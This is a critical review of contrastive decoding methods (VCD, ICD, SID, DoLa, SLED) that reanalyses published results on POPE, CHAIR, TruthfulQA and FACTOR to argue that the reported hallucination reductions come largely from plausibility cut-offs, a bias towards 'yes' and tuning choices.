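The experiments cover three methods that run the same model twice and subtract the second set of logits from the first. In the second run, Visual Contrastive Decoding (VCD) adds noise to the image, Instruction Contrastive Decoding (ICD) adds a misleading instruction, and Self-Introspective Decoding (SID) keeps only the parts of the image that matter least in the model's early layers. All three use the plausibility cut-off.

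On a yes-or-no question, only the margin $m$ matters, meaning the logit of "yes" minus the logit of "no". If $m'$ is the margin in the corrupted run, VCD and SID compute

$$m_{\text{contrast}} = m + \alpha\,(m - m')$$

where $\alpha$ is the strength of the contrast, usually 1 (not the cut-off threshold). Suppose that a model leans towards "no" with a margin of −1, and that noise hides the object and lowers the margin to −3. The contrast gives −1 + 2 = +1, so the answer becomes "yes". The calculation is the same whether or not the object is in the picture.

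Yin, Si and Wang (2025), in *The Mirage of Performance Gains*, found this pattern on POPE, a benchmark of yes-or-no questions about objects in pictures. They used LLaVA-v1.5-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters connected to an image encoder. The right answer is "yes" for half of POPE's questions, so the last two columns below can be calculated from the accuracy and the share of "yes" answers. All figures are percentages of all questions.

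| Question set | Decoding | Accuracy | "Yes" answers | Correct "yes" | False "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, random | Greedy | 87.1 | 39.2 | 38.1 | 1.1 |
| | VCD | 88.6 | 46.4 | 42.5 | 3.9 |
| GQA, adversarial | Greedy | 80.9 | 54.0 | 42.4 | 11.6 |
| | VCD | 78.0 | 63.3 | 45.6 | 17.7 |

COCO and GQA are collections of pictures. The random set asks about absent objects chosen at random, and the adversarial set asks about absent objects that often appear alongside the ones in the picture. VCD raised accuracy on the random set, where the model said "no" too often, and lowered it on the adversarial set. VCD is supposed to prevent false "yes" answers, but they became more common on both sets. On COCO they more than tripled, but accuracy still rose because the model found more of the objects that were there.

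The noisy pictures explain the direction of the change. When Yin and colleagues decoded from them alone, the share of "yes" answers fell to 28.2 percent on the COCO set and 41.3 percent on the GQA set. The noise mostly made the model miss objects, whereas VCD relies on noise making the model invent them. In one example, LLaVA counted four uncut fruits in the clean picture, then three, two and none as the noise increased.

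They then tried two control decoders, neither of which adds information about what the picture contains. One adds "Answer Yes if possible" to the prompt. The other answers "yes" whenever the probabilities of "yes" and "no" differ by less than a threshold $\tau$. On COCO, with three models and three question sets, the threshold rule scored higher than VCD in all nine comparisons, by 0.1 to 1.7 points. The added instruction scored higher than VCD in four, lower in four and the same in one.

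Yin and colleagues conclude that accuracy rises when the contrast brings the answers closer to an even split. This fits most of their COCO results, but not all of their data. On random questions from A-OKVQA, another picture collection, VCD moved LLaVA-7B's share of "yes" answers from 45.1 to 52.0 percent, closer to an even split, but accuracy fell from 88.6 to 86.8 percent. The threshold rule produced nearly the same share of "yes" answers, 51.3 percent, but its accuracy was 89.0 percent. So VCD did more harm there than a simple push towards "yes" would have, probably because its noise made some correct answers wrong.

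### Turning sampling into something closer to greedy decoding

Many papers on these methods compare them with random sampling, which is a weak baseline for yes-or-no questions. On COCO's random set, LLaVA-7B scored 83.6 percent with sampling and 87.1 percent with greedy decoding, so switching to greedy decoding added 3.5 points without any contrast.

The cut-off closes part of that gap. For the question of whether a picture showed a cell phone, the model gave "no" a probability of 91.2 percent and "yes" 8.8 percent, so sampling gives the wrong answer about once in 11 tries. A cut-off of 0.1 removes any answer with less than a tenth of the top probability, here 9.12 percent, so only "no" remains. If the probabilities had been 85 and 15 percent, the cut-off would have kept both answers, and sampling would still have given the wrong one 15 percent of the time. With two possible answers, a cut-off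 of 0.1 removes the less likely one only if its probability is below one in eleven.

To measure this effect, Yin and colleagues sampled with the cut-off but no contrast. These are their accuracies on GQA, in percent:

| Model | Question set | Sampling | Cut-off alone | VCD with sampling | Greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-7B | Random | 83.8 | 85.4 | 86.6 | 89.4 |
| | Popular | 77.3 | 78.6 | 78.7 | 84.0 |
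| | Adversarial | 75.1 | 76.3 | 76.4 | 80.9 |
| LLaVA-13B | Random | 84.6 | 86.1 | 86.7 | 89.5 |
| | Popular | 80.6 | 81.8 | 82.9 | 86.4 |
| | Adversarial | 78.2 | 79.5 | 80.3 | 82.2 |

Plain greedy decoding scores highest in every row, beating VCD by 1.9 to 5.3 points. It also beats the cut-off alone by several points, so calling the cut-off a switch to greedy decoding overstates its effect at this threshold.

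Yin and colleagues state that the gains are "entirely unrelated" to reducing hallucinations and that the cut-off accounts for nearly all of them. Their table does not quite support the second claim. VCD scored 0.1 to 1.2 points higher than the cut-off alone in all six rows and in three further comparisons with a third model, QwenVL. Across these nine comparisons, the average gain was 1.4 points for the cut-off and 2.0 for VCD, so the cut-off accounts for about 70 percent of VCD's gain. (The paper's text puts the cut-off's gain at about 2.5 percent, which is larger than any figure in the table.) On COCO's random set, the cut-off accounts for less than half of the gain, 1.8 of 4.2 points for LLaVA-7B.

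The remaining gain does not come from fewer hallucinated objects, though. In all nine comparisons on GQA, VCD produced more false "yes" answers than the cut-off alone. In the top row of the table, false "yes" answers rose from 4.9 to 8.0 percent of all questions, while correct ones rose from 40.3 to 44.6 percent. The evidence favours Yin and colleagues on this point.

The contrast may also make sampling less random, a side effect that the cut-off control does not reproduce. If the more likely of two answers leads by a logit margin of 2 with the clean picture and 0.5 with the noisy one, VCD raises the margin to 3.5. This lowers the chance of sampling the less likely answer from 12 to 3 percent. Sampling at a lower temperature would do the same without the noisy picture.

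### Whether the contrast responds to errors

VCD produces more false "yes" answers in total, but the totals do not show whether the contrast affects false and correct answers differently. Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*, using 9,000 POPE questions about COCO pictures. (MLLMs are multimodal large language models, which take pictures as well as text.) With greedy decoding, LLaVA-7B gave 3,453 correct "yes" answers and about 260 false ones.

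For each "yes" answer, they computed the shift, $m - m'$. A selective method should push false answers away from "yes" more strongly than correct ones. They measured this with the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen false "yes" shifts further from "yes" than a randomly chosen correct one. A value of 0.5 means no relation and 1 means perfect separation.

| Method | AUC (95% interval) | Mean shift, false "yes" | Mean shift, correct "yes" | False "yes" answers pushed further towards "yes" |
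|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCD | 0.523 (0.49–0.55) | +3.32 | +3.60 | 96.5% |
| ICD | 0.639 (0.60–0.67) | −0.17 | −0.06 | 25.7% |
| SID | 0.691 (0.66–0.72) | +1.61 | +3.11 | 79.7% |

The median margin of these answers was 3.16, which corresponds to a 96 percent probability of "yes". ICD shifted the margins in the right direction, but too little to change many answers. VCD and SID shifted most of the false answers in the wrong direction.

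An AUC near 0.5 could also mean that the test is insensitive, but two checks by Bendre and colleagues make the result for VCD convincing. They trained a probe on the model's hidden states to estimate whether the object was present, then built an artificial shift that lowered "yes" when the object was probably absent. This shift reached an AUC of 0.88. They also mixed small amounts of a selective signal into the real shifts, and the test detected amounts 9 to 24 times smaller than the methods' average shifts.

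The model had the information that a selective contrast would need. From layer 8 of 32 onwards, the probe could detect whether an object was present. But the corrupted runs retained much of the same information, with AUCs of 0.78 to 0.94 for object presence. Bendre and colleagues argue that the subtraction therefore largely cancels this information.

Their conclusion that the shift is unrelated to hallucination is too strong for ICD and SID, whose AUC intervals lie well above 0.5. They discount these two results because the difference between false and correct answers explains less than 3 percent of the variation in the shifts. But only 7 percent of the "yes" answers were false, and when one group is that small, even a moderate difference between the averages explains little of the variation. If the two groups were the same size and the shifts in each were normally distributed with equal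 variance, an AUC of 0.691 would correspond to about 11 percent of the variation.

Even so, SID may not be adding any information. Correct answers probably have larger margins to begin with. If the corrupted run halved every margin, the shift would be larger for confident answers, and the AUC would rise above 0.5 even though no greedy answer would change. Comparing false and correct answers with similar original margins would show whether SID adds information.

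VCD's shifts provide some evidence of this kind of stretching. They averaged about +3.6 on "yes" answers but only +1.23 across all 9,000 questions, which implies about −0.4 on "no" answers. VCD therefore tends to exaggerate the answer the model already favours, as well as pushing towards "yes" overall. Bendre and colleagues' description of the contrast as "a uniform translation of the margin" is therefore inaccurate.

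Yet a uniform translation gives a better score. Bendre and colleagues replaced the contrast with one constant, added to the margin of every question:

| Method | Accuracy with the contrast | Accuracy with its average shift as a constant |
|---|---|---|
| VCD | 85.04 | 86.48 |
| ICD | 85.04 | 84.93 |
| SID | 85.89 | 86.43 |

Greedy decoding scored 85.49 percent, and the best constant, +0.84, scored 86.86 percent. That constant was chosen on the test questions, which inflates its score, but probably only slightly, since only one number was tuned on 9,000 questions. The constants in the table were set without using the right answers, and two of the three still beat the real contrast. So for VCD and SID, the differences between questions made the results worse.

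The two groups' results agree closely. With two possible answers, Yin and colleagues' threshold rule is equivalent to adding a constant to the margin, and its accuracy averaged 86.8 percent over the three COCO sets. That is almost the best any constant achieves, so their $\tau$ was either well tuned or close to the best value by chance. Over the same sets, VCD's average gain over greedy decoding was less than 0.1 points in Yin and colleagues' experiments and slightly negative in Bendre and colleagues'. The gain of 1.5 points on the random set therefore depended on the choice of questions.

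### Image descriptions

A constant push towards "yes" has no direct counterpart when a model writes whole sentences. Bendre and colleagues therefore also asked three models to describe 500 COCO pictures in detail. The table shows the percentage of descriptions that mention at least one object that is not in the picture. This is one of the CHAIR metric's two scores, and lower is better.

| Decoding | LLaVA-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL3-8B |
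|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 57.4 | 31.2 | 33.5 |
| VCD | 57.2 | 28.8 | 33.5 |
| SID | 51.8 | 29.6 | 33.2 |
| Cut-off alone | 53.4 | 23.5 | 29.7 |
| Greedy | 50.0 | 22.8 | 29.4 |

Greedy decoding did best throughout. The cut-off alone did better than both contrasts on the two newer models, so adding the contrast cancelled most of the cut-off's benefit. On LLaVA, SID scored 1.6 points better than the cut-off alone, but with 500 pictures a percentage near 50 has a standard error of about 2 points.

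Yin and colleagues also found that VCD and SID made the model mention more objects that were not in the image than greedy decoding did. But their greedy CHAIR score for the same LLaVA model was 21.6 percent, less than half of the 50.0 percent in the table. Bendre and colleagues asked for detail and allowed up to 1,024 tokens, so longer descriptions could explain the difference. CHAIR scores from separate papers are comparable only if the descriptions have similar lengths.

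The cut-off helped without making sampled answers much more like greedy ones. Bendre and colleagues measured the vocabulary overlap between sampled and greedy answers to 60 other questions about pictures. With Qwen2.5-VL, a cut-off of 0.1 raised the overlap only from 0.37 to 0.43, where 1 means identical vocabulary, yet it achieved most of greedy decoding's improvement on CHAIR. The benefit probably comes from removing very unlikely words, which can introduce objects that are not in the picture.

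They next looked at the adjustments to individual words. For every method and model, the contrast had raised the logits of absent objects in the models' descriptions more often than it had lowered them. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a decoder tends to select words whose logits it has just raised, so even random adjustments would mostly be positive among the selected words.

Their wider sample, which includes the ten leading candidates at each step, avoids that problem. In all three models, SID raised the logits of objects in the picture relative to those of absent objects. On LLaVA, the average change was +0.51 for objects in the picture and −0.19 for absent ones. Bendre and colleagues emphasise that the contrast moved both groups in the same direction in most cases. But adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so only the difference between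 the two changes matters. Although that difference favoured objects in the picture, SID was no better than greedy decoding at describing pictures.

The last control kept the cut-off but replaced the contrast with random numbers from a normal distribution with the same mean and spread. The share of LLaVA's descriptions that mentioned an absent object was 57.2 percent with VCD and 51.4 percent with random numbers in its place. For SID, the shares were 51.8 and 51.5 percent. These are averages over three runs, reported without error bars. The procedure's description does not specify whether each candidate word received its own random number. If all the candidates at a step shared one, it would cancel out in the softmax and the control would be identical to the cut-off alone. Either way, VCD's adjustments did no better than numbers that contain no information about the picture.

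Bendre and colleagues acknowledge that they examined the internal shifts in only one model on one benchmark. CHAIR covers only 80 kinds of object, so it misses other hallucinations. None of the models in either study had more than 13 billion parameters, and larger ones may behave differently.

### The cut-off in text models

The cut-off works the same way for text. It removes unlikely tokens during sampling, which can improve factuality even without a contrast, but on its own it doesn't change greedy decoding because the most probable token always survives.

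DoLa's main result, a gain of 12 to 17 points on free-form TruthfulQA, cannot come from turning sampling into greedy decoding, because Chuang and colleagues used greedy decoding throughout that test. The same applies to their two reasoning benchmarks, StrategyQA (yes-or-no questions that require several facts) and GSM8K (arithmetic word problems). They did sample, at a temperature of 0.7, for Vicuna QA, a set of 80 open-ended questions on which GPT-4 compared the replies. Sampling with the cut-off alone would be a useful control only for that benchmark.

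Chuang and colleagues ran a partial control on FACTOR, where the cut-off affects the scores of ready-made sentences through its floor. They kept DoLa's formula but picked the earlier layer at random. On the Wikipedia set, LLaMA-13B's accuracy was 62.6 percent with ordinary scoring, 54.8 percent with random layers and 66.2 percent with DoLa. Random layers also lowered the scores of the 33- and 65-billion-parameter models and slightly raised those of the 7-billion-parameter model. The cut-off combined with an arbitrary contrast is therefore not enough to produce DoLa's gain. The floor alone might still help, since a harmful contrast could hide its benefit.

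Chuang and colleagues take this result as evidence that DoLa must choose the layer with the largest divergence for each token. In another of their experiments, however, a version that always subtracted the same early layer, chosen on validation data, scored higher than DoLa in seven of eight comparisons on FACTOR. This suggests that the choice of layer matters on FACTOR, but that it doesn't have to be made again for every token.

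Li and colleagues varied the threshold of the original cut-off, but they measured the text's quality, not its accuracy. We can only guess how much of the image-model result applies to text models until a study samples a text model's answers to factual questions with the cut-off but without the contrast.

### The repetition penalty

DoLa also applies a repetition penalty of 1.2 when generating answers, which can change a greedy answer without any contrast. Suppose a question asks for the capital of Washington State, and "Washington" has a logit of 18 and "Olympia" has 16. If the penalty covers words in the prompt, it lowers "Washington" to 15, so the decoder outputs "Olympia". If the question asks which president Washington State is named after, the same penalty could make the decoder miss the right answer.

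A repetition penalty of 1.2 may have less effect in DoLa than in ordinary decoding. Ordinary decoding divides a repeated word's logit by 1.2, so a logit of 18 falls by 3. If DoLa's decoder applies the penalty after the contrast, it divides a log-ratio instead, and a log-ratio of 1.39 falls by only 0.23. A repeated word with a log-ratio of zero would receive no penalty. The same setting would then penalise repetition much more heavily in the baseline than in DoLa.

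Other penalties avoid this dependence on scale. *MAGA-Bench* (2026) gives the formulas for a presence penalty, which subtracts a fixed amount from the score of any token that has already appeared, and a frequency penalty, which subtracts more each time the token appears. Both subtract the same amount whether the token's score was 18 or 1.39.

An appendix to the DoLa paper tests several strengths of the repetition penalty on StrategyQA and GSM8K. The penalty improved DoLa's scores and lowered the baseline's. The simplest explanation is that DoLa tends to repeat itself in long chains of reasoning, though the difference in scale may contribute. The test does not cover free-form TruthfulQA, where answers are short and repetition should be less of a problem.

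Chuang and colleagues do not say whether the baselines in their main table also had the repetition penalty. In the instructions for Chuang's *Code for the paper "DoLa"*, the TruthfulQA commands for ordinary decoding and for DoLa differ only in the list of layers. Neither command mentions a repetition penalty, so the scripts' default settings determine whether one is applied.

If the baseline had no penalty, DoLa's score reflects both the contrast and the penalty. If the baseline had the same penalty, the penalty may have weakened it, as the results on the reasoning benchmarks suggest. Running both decoders with and without the penalty would resolve both problems, and the fairest comparison would use the better setting for each.

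Repetition penalties can also move scores by themselves in other text tasks. *Precision–Recall Trade-off on the Inference Level for LLMs in Grammatical Error Correction* (2026) reports that values above 1 made models correct more errors but also make more wrong changes, while values below 1 had the opposite effect. It concentrates on values from 0.97 to 1.03, far closer to 1 than DoLa's 1.2. Correcting grammar mostly means copying the input, so a penalty on repeated words encourages changes. The effect on short factual answers could be much smaller.

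*LZ Penalty* (2025) measures how the accuracy of the reasoning model QwQ-32B on difficult science and mathematics questions changes with the frequency penalty and the temperature. These questions test long reasoning more than recall. *Penalty Decoding* (2023) tests open-ended English text generation with models no larger than GPT2-XL, and lists the effect on factual information as a subject for future research.

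The finding that VCD cannot distinguish false answers from correct ones does not transfer to DoLa, because DoLa takes its contrasting scores from an early layer of a text model, while VCD gets them using a noisy picture. Researchers could run a similar test on DoLa by measuring, among answers with similar original probabilities, whether the contrast lowers the probability of the model's wrong answers more than that of its correct ones.

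DoLa's lower refusal rate may be an effect similar to the push towards "yes". The "I" that begins a refusal competes with words that begin an assertion, much as "no" competes with "yes" on POPE. A control without any contrast between layers would use greedy decoding and subtract a constant from the logit of "I" at the start of each answer, with the constant chosen so that the model refuses as often as it does under DoLa. This control could plausibly reproduce much of the gain for LLaMA-33B, which often refused under greedy decoding, but not for LLaMA-7B, which rarely did.

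## Repeating the same method on other model families

DoLa assumes that in language models generally, not just LLaMA, later layers add facts that earlier layers lack. If so, contrasting these layers should also help other models with a similar design.

Chuang and colleagues tested the method on MosaicML's MPT-7B, a 32-layer model. On free-form TruthfulQA, its truthful-and-informative rate rose from 26.6 to 46.0 percent, a larger gain than for any of the LLaMA models. Its truthful rate rose from 37.3 to 53.4 percent. If the combined figure counts answers that passed both tests, about 16 of the 19 points came from more truthful answers and 3 from fewer uninformative ones. The paper gives no refusal rate or multiple-choice scores for MPT-7B, so the gain can't be checked against them. On FACTOR the gains were smaller, at 1.1 points on the news set and 3.3 on Wikipedia, and the score for arithmetic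 word problems fell from 8.3 to 8.0 percent.

### Ten models from seven families

Da Silva and colleagues ran DoLa on ten base models, counting Llama 1, 2 and 3 as separate families. They kept the softmax step, which was left out of the original TruthfulQA scores. The figures below are percentages, with ordinary scoring first and DoLa second.

| Model | TruthfulQA MC1 | TruthfulQA MC2 | FACTOR news |
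|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 26 → 32 | 41 → 52 | 58 → 63 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 23 → 26 | 37 → 52 | 51 → 48 |
| Llama 2 7B | 29 → 29 | 43 → 44 | 72 → 73 |
| Llama 3 8B | 32 → 32 | 49 → 49 | 76 → 76 |
| Mistral 7B | 32 → 32 | 48 → 48 | 76 → 76 |
| OLMo 7B | 25 → 25 | 40 → 40 | 67 → 67 |
| Qwen 2 7B | 39 → 37 | 58 → 51 | 69 → 68 |
| Llama 2 70B | 37 → 34 | 54 → 54 | 83 → 82 |
| Llama 3 70B | 35 → 35 | 56 → 56 | 85 → 86 |
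| Qwen 2 72B | 44 → 39 | 63 → 46 | 82 → 82 |

Only LLaMA-7B and Pythia gain on TruthfulQA. Qwen 2 72B loses 5 points on MC1, about 41 questions out of 817.

The procedure for choosing settings favoured DoLa. For each model, Da Silva and colleagues tried four ranges of candidate layers at a cut-off of $\alpha = 0.1$, kept the range with the highest MC1, and then tried six values of $\alpha$ on it. The table reports the best of these nine settings, scored on the same questions used to choose it. If nine equally good settings had independent random errors with a standard deviation of one point, the best score would be about 1.5 points too high on average. The errors here are strongly correlated, so the actual bias is smaller, but on MC1 and FACTOR it always favours DoLa. Finding no gain despite this bias is stronger evidence against a gain than finding none with a single preset value.

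That reasoning does not apply to MC2, which was not used to choose $\alpha$. Qwen 2 72B's MC2 dropped 17 points at $\alpha = 0.5$, the setting with the best MC1. At $\alpha = 0.1$, its MC2 dropped only 3 points, to 59.7 percent, and its MC1 was one point lower than in the table.

Some baselines in the paper's appendix also differ from those in its main table. For Qwen 2 7B, the appendix gives a baseline MC1 of 35.5 percent rather than the main table's 39, which turns DoLa's loss into a gain of 1.8 points. But the appendix's three baseline scores for this model match, to four decimal places, DoLa's scores with the lower half of the layers. Someone probably copied them into the wrong column, so the main table is more reliable here. For Llama 3 70B, the main table shows no change, while the appendix shows a loss of 1.5 points.

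### Agreement between benchmarks

Better access to stored facts should raise scores on both TruthfulQA and FACTOR. There is no particular reason to expect the same of a side effect that suits TruthfulQA's short answers, such as a preference for longer ones, because FACTOR uses full sentences.

LLaMA-7B passes this test, though only with a different cut-off and different layers for each benchmark. Pythia fails it, because its MC1 rises by 3.6 points but its FACTOR score falls by 3.3 even at the best of the six cut-offs. Without a cut-off, the setting that gave Pythia its TruthfulQA gain, FACTOR accuracy falls from 51 to 28 percent, when guessing would give 25. (The two runs used different candidate layers.) It would be strange for a method to improve Pythia's recall and also leave it almost unable to tell a true sentence from an edited one.

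Scores fell just as far for GPT2-Medium, the small model on which Chuang and colleagues found no benefit. Its news score dropped from 41.0 to 22.2 percent and its Wikipedia score from 31.6 to 20.9 percent.

### When answers gain probability

To look for the reason, Da Silva and colleagues used the logit lens to track the probabilities of correct and incorrect TruthfulQA answers across each network's layers. Both stayed low through much of the network, then began to rise at the same layer.

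This matters because of how the subtraction works. For a correct token $c$ and a wrong token $w$ that both survive the cut-off, the difference between their DoLa scores is

$$F(c) - F(w) = \log \frac{q_N(c)}{q_N(w)} - \log \frac{q_M(c)}{q_M(w)}$$

The first term compares the two tokens' probabilities at the final layer, and the second compares them at the early layer. If the early layer gives both tokens the same probability, the second term is zero and DoLa keeps the final layer's order. Suppose the final layer gives the wrong answer 0.5 and the right one 0.3, and the early layer gives each 0.00003. The log-ratios are 9.72 and 9.21, so the wrong answer still scores higher. DoLa would reverse the order only if the early layer gave the wrong answer more than five-thirds of the probability it gave the right one. DoLa's Seattle and Olympia example assumes this kind of early-layer bias toward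 Seattle, the better-known city.

The plots alone are not decisive because they show ordinary probabilities, where 0.00006 and 0.00003 both look like zero, while DoLa uses ratios. If the early layer gave the wrong answer 0.00006 and the right one 0.00003, the ranking of the two answers would flip. Da Silva and colleagues also report the simultaneous rise for LLaMA-7B and Pythia, both of which gained on TruthfulQA, so the rise alone cannot explain why other models did not gain.

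At the chosen settings, DoLa seems to have changed almost nothing in Llama 3 8B, Mistral and OLMo, where its MC2 is within 0.05 points of ordinary scoring. If the contrast had corrected some answers and spoiled others, MC1 might still have come out even, but MC2 depends on the size of every probability and would be unlikely to match so closely in three models. The contrast would have little effect if the early layer's distribution were nearly flat, because subtracting it would shift every token's score by almost the same amount, and the softmax cancels a uniform shift. DoLa's selection rule makes this more likely because it picks the layer that differs most from the final one, and a flat distribution differs greatly from a sharply peaked one.

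It is unclear why the families differ. Da Silva and colleagues first suspected the second stage of pretraining that many recent models go through, but OLMo already showed the late rise after 100 billion training tokens, early in its first stage. They found no pattern in the number of layers, attention type or vocabulary size. They also measured how strongly each layer changes the network's running vector, and found that the updates fade at different depths in different models, roughly where the predicted token's probability starts to climb. Lastly, they guessed that the amount or quality of training data may explain the difference. The amounts they list fit this. Pythia and LLaMA-7B, the two models that gained on TruthfulQA, saw 300 billion and 1 trillion tokens, while the other models with published figures saw between 2 trillion and more than 15 trillion. However, these two models are also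 among the oldest and differ from the rest in other ways.

### A conflicting result on Mistral

In *Attention-Guided Layer Selection for Contrastive Decoding in Large Language Models*, Sakai, Kertkeidkachorn and Shirai (2026) reran DoLa on the four LLaMA models, Gemma-7B and the same version of Mistral. Mistral's MC1 rose from 30.8 to 35.1 percent and its MC2 from 48.0 to 56.3. Gemma gained about as much. The Mistral baselines are close to those of Da Silva and colleagues, so the disagreement comes from the DoLa runs.

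One possible cause is a gap in the earlier search. At $\alpha = 0.1$, Mistral's MC1 scores for the four layer ranges differed by at most one question. Da Silva and colleagues then used the range that covers all layers. They report no Mistral run that combines the upper half with $\alpha = 0$, the combination that produced LLaMA-7B's gain. Sakai and colleagues used Mistral's upper half for at least one of their own variants. Their gain may therefore be real, and the null result on Mistral may apply only to a contrast with very early layers.

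However, Sakai and colleagues also chose the early layer by attention, the weights that determine how much a model draws on each earlier token. One rule picks the layer with the most spread-out attention, and another picks the layer with the most concentrated attention. On Mistral, these opposite rules gave identical scores on all three metrics, within 0.1 points of DoLa's. If it makes no difference which layer the decoder subtracts, the gain probably doesn't come from facts that emerge at a particular depth.

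A missing softmax could produce a gain of this kind. The paper's formula includes the softmax, but its evaluation follows the DoLa protocol, which left it out on this task. The available scores don't show whether this explains the gain, because Da Silva and colleagues' scores for Mistral without the softmax, 33.5 percent on MC1 and 62.8 percent on MC2, don't match the paper's either. Publishing the paper's scores with and without the softmax would show whether it does.

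The gain is also not clear on FACTOR. The best news score that Sakai and colleagues report for Mistral is 76.3 percent, half a point above the baseline that Da Silva and colleagues measured. The July 2026 rerun also used models from 2023 and early 2024, so it is a poor guide to the open models in use today.

### Languages other than English

*Multilingual Contrastive Decoding via Language-Agnostic Layers Skipping* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) found a different mismatch between early and late layers. When Mistral-7B solved problems in Chinese, its early layers mostly predicted English tokens, and Chinese tokens appeared only in the last few layers. Subtracting an early layer's predictions would then raise the scores of Chinese tokens in general, whether they belong to a right or wrong answer.

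They tested DoLa on MGSM, a set of arithmetic word problems in 11 languages, and on three English reasoning benchmarks. These tests measure reasoning more than factual recall. The table gives the change in accuracy from ordinary decoding to DoLa, in percentage points. The middle column is the average change for German, French, Spanish, Russian, Chinese and Japanese.

| Model | MGSM, English | MGSM, six other languages | Three English benchmarks |
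|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | +0.4 | +0.7 | 0.0 |
| DeepSeek 7B | −6.0 | −6.9 | −6.5 |
| Baichuan 2 7B | −2.4 | +1.1 | +1.3 |
| LLaMA 3 8B | −0.8 | −0.4 | −3.3 |
| LLaMA 2 13B | −2.0 | +0.3 | +1.3 |

Zhu and colleagues blame the language mismatch for DoLa's poor multilingual results. Their observation about the layers is convincing, but the scores give little evidence that the mismatch is the main cause. On MGSM, only DeepSeek did worse in the other languages than in English, and only slightly. DeepSeek and LLaMA 3 also lost several points on English-only benchmarks. On one of these, a five-option multiple-choice test, DeepSeek fell from 24.4 to 14.6 percent, below the 20 percent expected from guessing, so DoLa may have left many of its replies without a usable answer.

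Their alternative decoder skips about an eighth of the layers in the lower half of the network. It then subtracts the output of this reduced network, which has passed through all the top layers, instead of the early readout. With randomly placed skips, Mistral's average over the 11 languages rose from 24.5 to 29.2 percent and LLaMA 3's from 38.5 to 42.7. English also improved, by 4.8 points for Mistral, which suggests that subtracting a finished prediction works better in any language. *PruneCD* (2025) applies a similar idea to factuality, contrasting the full model with a copy that has some layers removed.

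### SLED

*SLED* (Zhang, Juan and colleagues, 2024) proposed another way to use the early layers. The method compares the final logits with those of earlier layers to estimate which tokens the model's hidden knowledge supports, then moves the final logits partway towards that estimate. Its main settings are the number of top tokens it considers and the "evolution rate", which controls the size of the adjustment (*Decoding Uncertainty*, 2025).

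Zhang and colleagues report consistent improvements in factual accuracy on multiple-choice, free-form and reasoning tasks, by up to 20 percent over existing decoding methods. The 20 percent figure is a maximum, and we can't tell from it how much a typical model gains or whether gains in different families have the same cause.

Moving SLED to newer models has also taken extra work. *Active Layer-Contrastive Decoding Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Model Generation* (2025) describes upgrading the code for recent models, after contact with the SLED team, and searching again for the two best settings for each model using the arithmetic problems in GSM8K. A later "SLED" result on another family may therefore come from different code and settings tuned for arithmetic, so a failure there would not show that the original method fails at factual recall.

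### Why equal gains can mean different things

Even in a careful replication, gains are hard to compare between families because two models that both gain 3 points may have changed in quite different ways.

Headroom, the distance between a model's baseline and the maximum score, explains part of this. On FACTOR news, LLaMA-7B gained 4.1 points and Llama 3 70B gained 1.0, but the gains are much closer as shares of each model's errors removed, at 10 and 6 percent. Alongside the change in points, researchers can report the share of wrong answers the method corrected and the share of correct answers it made wrong. Headroom does not explain the null results on TruthfulQA, because Llama 3 8B still got more than two thirds of the MC1 questions wrong.

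Tokenisation affects scores that sum log-probabilities over tokens. LLaMA-7B has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and Qwen 2 about 152,000, and a larger vocabulary usually splits the same sentence into fewer tokens. Suppose a decoder adds 0.5 per token to an answer's total log-probability. If one model family splits a long answer into 12 tokens and a short one into 4, the long answer gains 4 points relative to the short one. If another family splits the same answers into 9 and 3 tokens, the long answer gains only 3 points. Dividing each answer's total by its length in bytes, which is the same for every model, makes the scores more comparable than dividing by its number of tokens.

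Layers with the same number or at the same percentage of depth may also do different things in different networks. MPT-7B uses the same matrix to embed input tokens and to predict output tokens, so a readout from its layer 0 mostly returns the input token. Chuang and colleagues excluded that layer for this reason. In Gemma 2 9B, Da Silva and colleagues found early layers that already gave their top token a probability of nearly 1. Each family needs its own layer search, with the same number of attempts and a final score computed on questions not used in the search.

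Instruction tuning often makes a model more certain of its next token, so the cut-off more often leaves a single candidate and the contrast has no effect. A decoder might then fail on a chat model simply because there was seldom more than one candidate. Comparing base models with base models avoids some of this problem, and counting the steps at which at least two tokens survived the cut-off would show how often the contrast could have affected the output.

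The prompt is harder to equalise. A base model can readily continue the six worked examples in Da Silva and colleagues' prompt, but a chat model is trained on text with markers around each message. If the format causes errors in one family, a decoder can raise that family's score by correcting them, without affecting recall. Running each model with its own template, with a shared plain prompt and with several wordings would show whether the gain depends on the format.

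In free-form tests, the gains also depend on when models refuse to answer, which differs between families such as Llama and Gemma. Comparing accuracy only on the questions that a model answered under both decoders removes most of this effect, provided that the change in refusals is reported alongside the accuracy.

Newer models may also have been trained on the benchmark. TruthfulQA has been public since 2021, and a model trained on its questions and answers could score well by repeating them. A penalty that disrupts memorised wording would then lower the score, even if it didn't affect the model's other knowledge. This could have contributed to the losses of Qwen 2 72B, which had the highest TruthfulQA baseline of the ten models, but nobody has tested this. A test could use questions written after the model's training ended, about facts that were well known before then.

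## A test design that separates the explanations

Each study so far rules out one or two explanations for a gain, but the studies usually use different models and questions, so their results are hard to combine. A research group could test all the explanations on one set of questions. The plan below uses DoLa on a text model as an example, but most of it applies to any decoding penalty.

### Fixing the claim and the budget

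The group first writes down a testable prediction, which is that DoLa corrects a larger share of the recoverable facts that greedy decoding misses than of the unrecoverable ones, and that a random disturbance of the same size produces a smaller gap between the two shares. "DoLa improves factuality" is too vague, because a drop in refusals would satisfy it. The group also sets a margin, say one percentage point, within which it will call two decoders equal. Otherwise it could mistake a noisy experiment that finds no difference for proof that a control matches the method.

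The group then tries the same number of settings for every decoder, on questions excluded from the final score. In *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025) examined the effect of unequal tuning on results for min-p, a sampling rule that amounts to the plausibility cut-off without a contrast. In one of the original comparisons, min-p's developers had tried about twice as many settings for it as for nucleus sampling and about ten times as many as for plain sampling. Schaeffer and colleagues reran the samplers on arithmetic word problems, drew equal numbers of settings at random for each, and compared the best scores. Min-p's advantage largely disappeared. Greedy decoding has few settings, but the group can make up the number by varying repetition penalties and prompt wordings.

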